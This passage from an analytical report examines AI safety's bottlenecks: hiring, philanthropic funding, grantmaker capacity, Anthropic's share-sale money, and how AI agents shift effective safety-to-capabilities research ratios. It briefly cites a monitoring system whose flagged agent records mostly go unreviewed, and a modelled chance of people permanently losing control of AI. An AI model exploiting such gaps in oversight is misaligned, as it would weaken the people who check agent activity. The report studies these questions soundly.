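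MATS had done a similar study in 2024, with 31 interviews. According to *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, frontier companies then wanted experienced experimenters to clear a backlog of experiments. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted experimenters, while those with 10 to 30 prioritised managers and good communicators. The kind of people an organisation most needs therefore seems to change as it grows. When a reader asked how accurate the 2024 predictions had been, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally checked, but that the predictions seemed to point in the right direction.

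Outside research, employers look for quite different people. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports an 80,000 Hours survey of leaders of safety organisations. These leaders had the most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understood AI safety. Several thought that one to three years of relevant experience and a short course could be enough for jobs other than technical research.

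Senior operations staff are also scarce, and a lack of them can stop an organisation from hiring anyone else. Employers can usually recruit accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but it is harder to find people to run a research programme or manage hiring, because those roles require both management experience and a good knowledge of AI safety. Experienced managers rarely have that knowledge, and the people who do are mostly young.

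Advertised posts still attract plenty of applicants. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with people who lead organisations or help them recruit. One organisation received 670 applications for a special projects post. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who immediately looked qualified. Even so, posts stayed open for months, and some employers would rather leave a post empty than risk a wrong hire. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

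An employer with 20 qualified candidates for one post may lack money or managers, but it may also lack a reliable way to tell which of them would do the job well. One organisation found that people with impressive operations careers did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Several experienced applicants met interviewers who knew little about the work they were hiring for.

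These interviews probably make the problem look worse than it is, because most of the professionals came forward after an earlier article on the same subject, and people who found a job quickly had less reason to take part. Even so, applications take up a lot of time. If each of the 670 applicants spent three hours on the special projects application, they spent 2,010 hours in total, more than one person works in a year.

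### Who pays for safety research

Most of the money that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gives away comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. The organisation directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026), so the $351 million was about a third of its giving that year.

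The *AI safety funder bulletin*, compiled in mid-2026, lists the main philanthropic funders. It gives amounts in millions of dollars and uses "staff" to mean people who work on AI safety.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | 8 |
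| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | 8 |
| Six smaller funders | About 30 | About 50 | 8 |
| **Total** | **About 555** | **About 1,780** | **109** |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied a little over 70% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 56% in 2026. Its giving more than doubles, but its share falls because Longview, which advises wealthy donors, and the OpenAI Foundation are expanding faster.

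Several of the numbers are guesses. The 2026 figure for Longview is double what it appeared to direct in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation figure is based on $130 million in grants so far and a plan to give away $1 billion across all causes. The total also counts some money twice, when one funder gives to another. Commitments are also larger than annual spending because some grants cover several years. Coefficient Giving's recent grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research covers two years, and its $68 million for Epoch AI covers three. If its grants last two years on average, $1 billion of commitments pays for about $500 million of work a year.

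The table leaves out governments and companies. The UK's AI Security Institute had annual funding of about £66 million in 2025, which would rank it above every philanthropic funder that year except Coefficient Giving. Frontier companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, but the sums are probably large. If Anthropic's safety research uses $23 million of computing a week, as in the earlier illustration, it would spend $1.2 billion a year on computing alone, more than the staff costs of all safety non-profits combined.

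Anthropic could afford to spend more on safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the company's filing that it had about $131 billion on hand, before its share sale raised another $81 billion. Its safety teams may well be short of chips or engineers, but only because the company has chosen to use them elsewhere, and donors can't change that by giving money.

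Companies also make some grants to outside researchers. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models that anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Such credits pay for experiments but not for researchers' living costs.

### What the largest funder avoids

When one funder supplies most of the money, work that it avoids can be hard to fund. By early 2025, Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants, had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on whether AI systems are conscious, and several organisations linked to the rationalist community, a movement around the forum LessWrong that took up AI risk early. It had also stopped funding many think tanks outside the United States, which were wary of seeming to be influenced by an American funder. Because it is a private foundation, the law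 bars it from funding political campaigns and tightly restricts its support for lobbying.

The excluded work isn't necessarily good, but Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as its own marginal grants for AI safety, because other donors can pay for things it can't. If that is right, money is considerably scarcer in some parts of the field than in others.

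### Whether grantmakers are the shortage

Perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world spend their working time investigating and recommending AI safety grants, according to a low-confidence estimate from March 2026. Including programme leaders and advisers raises the estimate to 70 to 90, so the 109 staff in the funders' table are a broader group. If the $1.8 billion to be given away in 2026 were divided equally among the 30 to 60, each would be responsible for $30 million to $60 million.

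Luke Muehlhauser, who leads a team of grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, argues in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that there are too few grantmakers. He expects a new recruit to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. With one fewer grantmaker, he writes, the money usually sits in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving also says that staff time is the main limit on its impact.

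Growth at Coefficient Giving is evidence that good proposals were not scarce. Its technical safety team tripled in about a year, and the team's grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, while its staff thought the value of each dollar stayed about the same. If good proposals had been scarce, this expansion should have led to worse grants. But the evidence is weakened by the fact that the same organisation set the budget, hired the staff and judged the results.

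In the comments on Muehlhauser's post, the blogger Scott Alexander said he could immediately name five organisations able to use another $10 million each, including METR and MATS. Alexander has sometimes assessed grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people for a month or two to do this. He couldn't see why Coefficient Giving needed more staff to fund well-known groups. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

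Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation may still lack money. It may want other funders, whose money is scarcer, or its use for more money may fall below Coefficient Giving's standard. It may also have found a use for more money only recently, or be waiting for someone to review its application. Only the last two reasons concern staff time. The first is a shortage of money, and the second is a judgement about which work deserves funding.

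Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, tested the claim by extrapolating McAleese's count to about 1,400 people in the field, or 28 for each of 50 grantmakers. If an average organisation has ten people, each grantmaker handles about three organisations, and many of those grants are simple renewals. People at companies and government institutes don't need grants, which reduces the workload further.

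A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that the people already in the field are the wrong ones to count, because much of the job is deciding which organisations should exist, finding founders and helping them start. That takes far longer than renewing a grant. This is a fair answer, but it changes the claim to one about new organisations, which need someone to spend months on them. Established groups can get money without many more grantmakers. Abramovitch replied that if money is plentiful and projects are few, some grantmakers might do more good by running projects themselves.

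Grantmaking has a similar supervisor problem. Muehlhauser says that people straight out of university can do the job well, but that Coefficient Giving can hire only so many before it needs more managers. One reader noted that the successful graduates Muehlhauser named had all attended Harvard or Oxford. Muehlhauser's team extended its application deadline because too few people had applied, and it often hires fewer people than planned.

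Funders can also get more out of their existing staff. Coefficient Giving now typically requires approval from only one person besides a grant's investigator. It approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. It also makes larger grants, such as $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Large grants take less staff time per dollar than many small ones, but they suit established leaders better than unknown applicants.

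*What's wrong with grantmaking* proposes that specialists work out what the field needs, design projects, and publish the plans. At present, applicants do the first two jobs themselves and also have to make the case that they are the right people to run the project, so grantmakers have to judge all of this at once. Under the proposal, grantmakers would only have to decide who could carry out the plans.

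### New money from share sales

In 2022 a fund backed by FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, quickly became a major supporter of AI safety, and some people quit their jobs to start organisations with its help. FTX went bankrupt that November. Funding fell back towards its earlier level, but more people were competing for it, so projects that would have got money a few months earlier no longer did.

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 could bring in far more money. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion at the price on 23 November. Employees have pledged shares worth roughly $23 billion, and the company matches their pledges at up to three to one. The seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, or about $112 billion at the sale price, but they can change their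 minds.

Without the founders' pledges, the total was about $144 billion on 23 November, down from $156 billion four days earlier. Each $10 change in the share price changes the total by about $16 billion, roughly nine times what philanthropic funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

Little of this has reached anyone yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until late that year for most of theirs. The Public Benefit Fund has no published timetable for its grants. Employees can also put their shares into donor-advised funds, which have no minimum yearly payout.

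Nobody knows how much will go to safety research. If 1% of the $144 billion went there over ten years, it would add $144 million a year, less than Longview alone expects to give in 2026. If 10% did, it would add $1.4 billion a year and nearly double the present total. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that charities working on poverty and animal welfare are also hoping for a share. Anthropic's recent gifts went mostly to other causes, including $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area. The company also gave $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, which is non-technical safety work.

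Donors who own Anthropic shares might also prefer technical research to campaigns that would slow the company, so the new money could leave the gaps in political work as wide as before.

The $250 million listed for the OpenAI Foundation in the funders' table is probably too high as an estimate of its spending on safety research. The foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has already started to pay out, but AI resilience is only one of its three initial programmes, and that programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of models. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 community organisations that will share $50 million.

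The prospect of new money has changed behaviour more than the money itself. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) puts the possible giving at $40 billion a year, dependent on the share sales of Anthropic and OpenAI. Coefficient Giving says it is expanding organisations now because they need time to hire before they can use such money. After FTX, an obvious risk is that an organisation that doubles its staff in expectation of gifts tied to one company's share price may have to lay people off if the price falls. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* raises the opposite concern, that much of the money could take years to spend because there are too few grantmakers. 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

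### People, money, capacity or ideas

MATS and Coefficient Giving both say that people are the scarcest resource. Coefficient Giving writes that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". A calculation shows how this can be true even though the number of fellows seems to contradict it.

Coefficient Giving's commitments for technical safety, security and field-building will rise by about $650 million this year. Spread over two years, at $300,000 a year for each researcher, the increase could employ about 1,080 more people. The 1,440 fellows in the earlier example could more than fill those jobs, but with four juniors to each supervisor, the new hires would need 270 supervisors. In a field that doubles every four years, about a quarter of researchers have at least eight years of experience. If that is true of McAleese's 620 technical researchers, only about 155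 have that much experience, and most of them already have teams or research of their own.

Some of the money will go to computing and higher salaries, so the real number of jobs will be smaller. Even if half the money went to these, the field would still need 135 more supervisors. Technical research is therefore mainly short of experienced people, and training more beginners will do little to fix that for several years. Recruiting senior researchers from companies and universities could help sooner. Coefficient Giving is trying this with Project Tailwind, which looks for founders of new safety organisations, particularly among staff at frontier companies.

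The view that money is scarcest is hard to defend for the best-known non-profits. Redwood Research and Epoch AI have just received large grants, and FAR.AI, another research group, obtained more than $30 million in commitments from several funders in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Alexander's five organisations might all use more money, but they are not short of it in the way smaller groups are. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, was trying to raise $400,000 to meet its target budget for 2026. The grant to Resolution was 400 times that amount. Funders may think less of the center's work, but the growth in funding has not reached every group.

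The case that money is short is strongest for independent researchers. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists three funders that specialise in small or fast grants to individuals and new projects: the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and BlueDot Impact. Together they give about $13 million a year, which would support 130 people at $100,000 each. That is less than 1% of the expected total for 2026, though the true share is higher because Coefficient Giving also supports some individuals. Manifund's 234 grants in 2025 averaged about $26,000, while Coefficient Giving's 226 averaged about $1.8 million. A grantmaker with $30 million to give out has little time for a $26,000 proposal, so a shortage of grantmakers has the same effect on these applicants as a shortage of money.

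Political advocacy is short of money for a different reason. Legal limits and concerns about reputation keep Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, out of much of it. Hiring more grantmakers there would not change that, but a few rich donors giving in their own names could reduce the shortage. Governments can't match company salaries, and some of their posts require citizenship or a security clearance, so a larger budget would not open those posts to most applicants.

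Most of the evidence that the capacity to choose and supervise is scarcest comes from the people who do that work. They know their workloads best, but they are also asking for applicants or donations. Still, the organisations that MATS interviewed lacked the capacity to absorb and develop the many juniors entering the field. Coefficient Giving also closed a programme that invited AI governance proposals, to give its staff more time to find founders for new projects. This explanation fits established non-profits and new organisations well, but it fits frontier companies less well because they can move experienced engineers to safety teams whenever they choose.

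A fourth view is that good research ideas are scarcest, in which case neither more people nor more money would help much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that paying proven geniuses from other fields millions of dollars would not produce great alignment work. He wrote that they would not know where the real difficulties lie, and that neither they nor the funders could tell good work from bad.

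The backlog of experiments at frontier companies in 2024 is evidence against Yudkowsky's view for experimental work, because it suggests researchers there had more ideas than they could test. Some policy advocates also complain that good proposals already exist but too few people turn them into bills and lobby for them. Yudkowsky's view is more plausible for the theory of how to align systems much more capable than people, where nobody agrees on what a solution would look like. Employers also told MATS that research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and drop poor ones, was perhaps the hardest skill to develop.

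One recent grant will test Yudkowsky's argument fairly directly. The institute that Coefficient Giving approved in 12 days belongs to Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and it aims to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. If they produce alignment research that specialists find useful, it will show that the shortage of ideas was partly a shortage of the right people, but Yudkowsky's argument will look stronger if nobody can apply their theorems.

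## Counting research work done by AI agents

A shortage of experienced researchers would matter less if AI agents could do some of their work. An agent is an AI model that runs programs, reads the results and chooses its next step, often for hours without human help. The headcounts given so far leave out agents, although by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems. The effective workforce in both safety and capabilities now includes agents as well as people, and the number of agents a team can run is limited by computing power rather than hiring.

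### How agents change the ratio

One possible unit for agent labour is the person-equivalent, meaning as much work as one researcher would do in the same time. If *N* researchers each have agents worth *a* person-equivalents, their effective workforce is

*N* × (1 + *a*).

A hypothetical company with 300 capabilities researchers and 10 safety researchers has a headcount ratio of 30 to 1. Its effective ratio depends on how much work AI agents do for each researcher.

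| Agents per capabilities researcher | Agents per safety researcher | Effective capabilities workforce | Effective safety workforce | Effective ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 10 | 30 to 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1,200 | 40 | 30 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,200 | 20 | 60 to 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 600 | 40 | 15 to 1 |

The headcount ratio is still accurate if agents help everyone equally. Otherwise it can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, even with these modest amounts of agent labour.

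A company may also divide its agents without regard to the number of people on each side. If it runs agents worth *M* person-equivalents and gives safety a share *p* of them, the effective ratio is

(300 + (1 − *p*) × *M*) / (10 + *p* × *M*).

If 6% of the agents work on safety, the ratio is about 18 to 1 when *M* is 1,000 and 16 to 1 when *M* is 10,000. As the number of agents grows, the number of people hardly matters, and the ratio approaches the company's 94 to 6 split of its agents. Agents narrow the gap here because 6% of them work on safety, compared with 3% of the researchers.

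Person-equivalents are hard to measure, partly because agents do work that nobody would have hired a person to do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026 to reduce one class of software errors. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Adding four person-years to the company's research effort would exaggerate the benefit, because without Claude nobody would probably have done the work.

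### How much research Anthropic's agents do

To measure automation, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, from no AI involvement to no human involvement. IT之家 reports that by August Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" roughly means that a person gave a high-level instruction and then only supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely alone. One weakness of the method is that Claude rated its own contribution.

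Agents' share of computing power is smaller. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), AI-led work took about 12% of Anthropic's research computing from 13 to 20 July. If both figures are right, AI-led work needs much less computing than other research, perhaps because people still direct the largest training runs.

The 12% given earlier alongside the 6% safety share was a different quantity, safety's share of the computing within AI-led work. The two 12% figures may be different readings of one number in Anthropic's release. If safety received 12% of the AI-led computing but only 6% of all research computing, Anthropic was using its agents disproportionately for safety. If 12% is the AI-led share of all research computing, it doesn't show how the agents' work was divided between safety and capabilities.

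Estimates of how much agents speed people up vary widely. Anthropic surveyed 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with its best model as they would without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It also found that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but coding is only part of research.

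Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to estimate how much the eightfold increase in code raises research output. In one of his models, researchers used to spend half their time coding, and their output is proportional to the square root of code times the square root of everything else. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa assumes, among other things, that the new code is as good as the old, and he notes that some colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

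### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees. The team also studied staff surveys, staffing and computing data, and test results for released and unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

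The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The unreleased models matter too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with public models alone, someone could still argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

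METR says that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore check only part of the argument. The direction of the finding is believable because it agrees with the staff survey and the automation figures, but "twice as fast" is a rough estimate.

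Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. He argues that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, and that this extra computing accounts for part of the acceleration. One model he uses makes progress proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45,

where labour includes both people and agents. Doubling progress through labour alone takes about 3.5 times as much labour, whereas doubling both inputs is enough. After allowing for the extra computing, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, but training is only one use of research computing, so the two claims don't directly contradict each other.

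Under the same formula, agents alone may be of limited help to a safety team. If the team's labour quadruples and its computing for experiments stays the same, its progress roughly doubles. If both quadruple, so does its progress. A university group that subscribes to a good coding agent but has few chips of its own is in the first position, while a capabilities team at a frontier company may be in the second.

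METR measured how fast models improve, which is the output of capabilities research. Safety research has no comparable measure of overall progress, so the best evidence about agents doing safety research comes from individual experiments.

### Safety problems that agents can and cannot do

Agents can do very well on a safety problem with a numerical score. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents proposed and ran their own experiments, shared findings with one another, and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work.

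People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents used about $18,000 of computing, which is three quarters of a MATS fellow's computing allowance. Two researchers at $300,000 a year each would have cost less, roughly $12,000 for a week, but the agents were still good value because they got much further.

Anthropic reported that Claude still lagged far behind people in choosing research goals, but its results on smaller decisions were more encouraging. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Its best model in November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly, and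 another Claude model judged the answers, the 64% doesn't show that models have better judgement than researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, though it applies only to choosing the next step in a project, not to judging whether the project is worth doing.

### Which side gains more

An optimistic reading of these results is that agents will relieve the shortage of safety researchers wherever someone can score the work. A team with a reliable test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) could have agents try hundreds of remedies while its members design the next test. The field could then get a lot of work done without first training thousands of people. However, agents would mostly help with the kind of work junior researchers do, and the field most lacks senior judgement.

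On a pessimistic view, agents will speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because capabilities goals are easier to score and capabilities researchers have more computing power. Anthropic regularly gives its models a small capabilities research task that a computer can score in seconds. The models have to make the code that trains a small AI model run faster without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025 its model made the code about three times as fast on average, and by April 2026 a newer one made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

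Epoch AI found that AI progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It cautions that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. Some important safety questions are hard to check this way. Researchers can count how often a model gives in to a user's mistaken opinion, but they have no answer key for whether a model much more capable than its supervisors would stay honest with them.

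A small difference in how much work agents can take over may have a large effect. If agents can do a fraction *f* of the work *k* times as fast, and people have to do the rest at the old speed, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f* / *k*).

Suppose agents work ten times as fast as people and can do 90% of capabilities research but only 50% of safety research. Capabilities research then goes 5.3 times as fast and safety research 1.8 times, so a ratio of 30 capabilities researchers to 1 safety researcher becomes an effective ratio of 87 to 1. Even infinitely fast agents could at most double the speed of safety research, because people would still have to do the other half.

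More agents also mean more work for the people who supervise them. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review only about 50 of them. If more agents work on capabilities projects, the company will need more reviewers or better automatic checks, and designing those checks is safety research.

The pessimistic reading fits the present evidence better for frontier companies, which have both the easily scored goals and the computing power. But the fractions in the example can change, because agents can take over more of the safety work each time someone turns a vague worry about AI behaviour into a reliable test. A researcher who is good at designing such tests may now add much more than one person's work. A company could also offset some of the capabilities side's advantage by giving safety a larger share of its agents.

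*AI Chip Users Documentation* (Epoch AI, 2026) explains how Epoch AI estimates the computing that five large developers use for research and for running their models. Outsiders can start from these estimates to work out effective ratios for several companies, but they would also need to know safety's share at each company.

### Where more computing for safety could come from

If computing limits safety research, expanding that research means taking computing from other uses. In Gan's model, a company starts by giving 50% of its computing to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Safety therefore starts with about 9% of the computing used for research, a larger share than Anthropic's 6%.

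The model covers the period from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Both numbers are forecasters' judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan also reports results for a 25% chance. In the model, a regulator tries to lower the risk without reducing customers' service too much or delaying progress by more than a year.

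Taking computing from capabilities research, unlike taking it from customers, slows that research down. Safety researchers then have more time before each new level of capability, but people also live with each risky level for longer. In Gan's main case, the benefit of the extra time outweighs the harm of the longer exposure, so a unit of computing taken from capabilities research reduces the risk by 25% more than a unit taken from customers.

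Slowing capabilities research also affects customers, who wait longer for better models and for the computing that becomes free once capabilities research is finished. Whether safety research should draw computing from customers or from capabilities research therefore depends on how much of that freed computing customers could use. If they could use all of it, taking computing from customers now yields about a third more safety for each unit of service lost. If they could use none of it, taking computing from capabilities research yields more safety by about the same margin. The two sources yield the same amount when customers end up with 63.5% of all computing.

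In Gan's main scenario, customers give up 11.5% of their service during the 18 months, or about two months of it. Spread evenly, this would raise safety's share from 5% to nearly 15%. Using more of the computing early works better, because knowledge gained early reduces all the later risk. The best plan of this kind lowers a 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, or a 25% chance to 14%. Allowing cuts to capabilities research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point.

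Whether to take computing from capabilities research or from customers depends heavily on the assumed numbers. Gan calculates that it should come from capabilities research once that research uses 64% of computing, even if customers could use all the computing this frees. Anthropic's accounts for 2026 show at least 73% of its computing spending going to uses other than serving paying customers, so the model favours taking Anthropic's computing from capabilities research. A regulator willing to take about a third of customers' services would reach the same answer. But if safety research produced less than about a sixth of the knowledge Gan assumes, slowing capabilities research would no longer reduce risk more than taking computing from customers.

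Changing the assumptions about how the risk builds up or how fast computing grows moves the break-even point much less. If the danger continued after the 18 months, the point would rise only from 63.5% to about 66%. The advice to spend early could fail if, as models improve, safety research becomes more than three times as productive. Amodei's comparison of early alignment research to studying psychology with bacteria suggests that an increase that large is possible.

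Gan's main case also assumes that, by the end of the period, better models will make capabilities research ten times as fast for the same computing but won't speed up safety research. Half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing and the other half grows with the square root of that computing, so doubling safety's share of computing from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If AI agents became as useful for safety research as for capabilities research, the same computing could improve safety considerably more than the model predicts.
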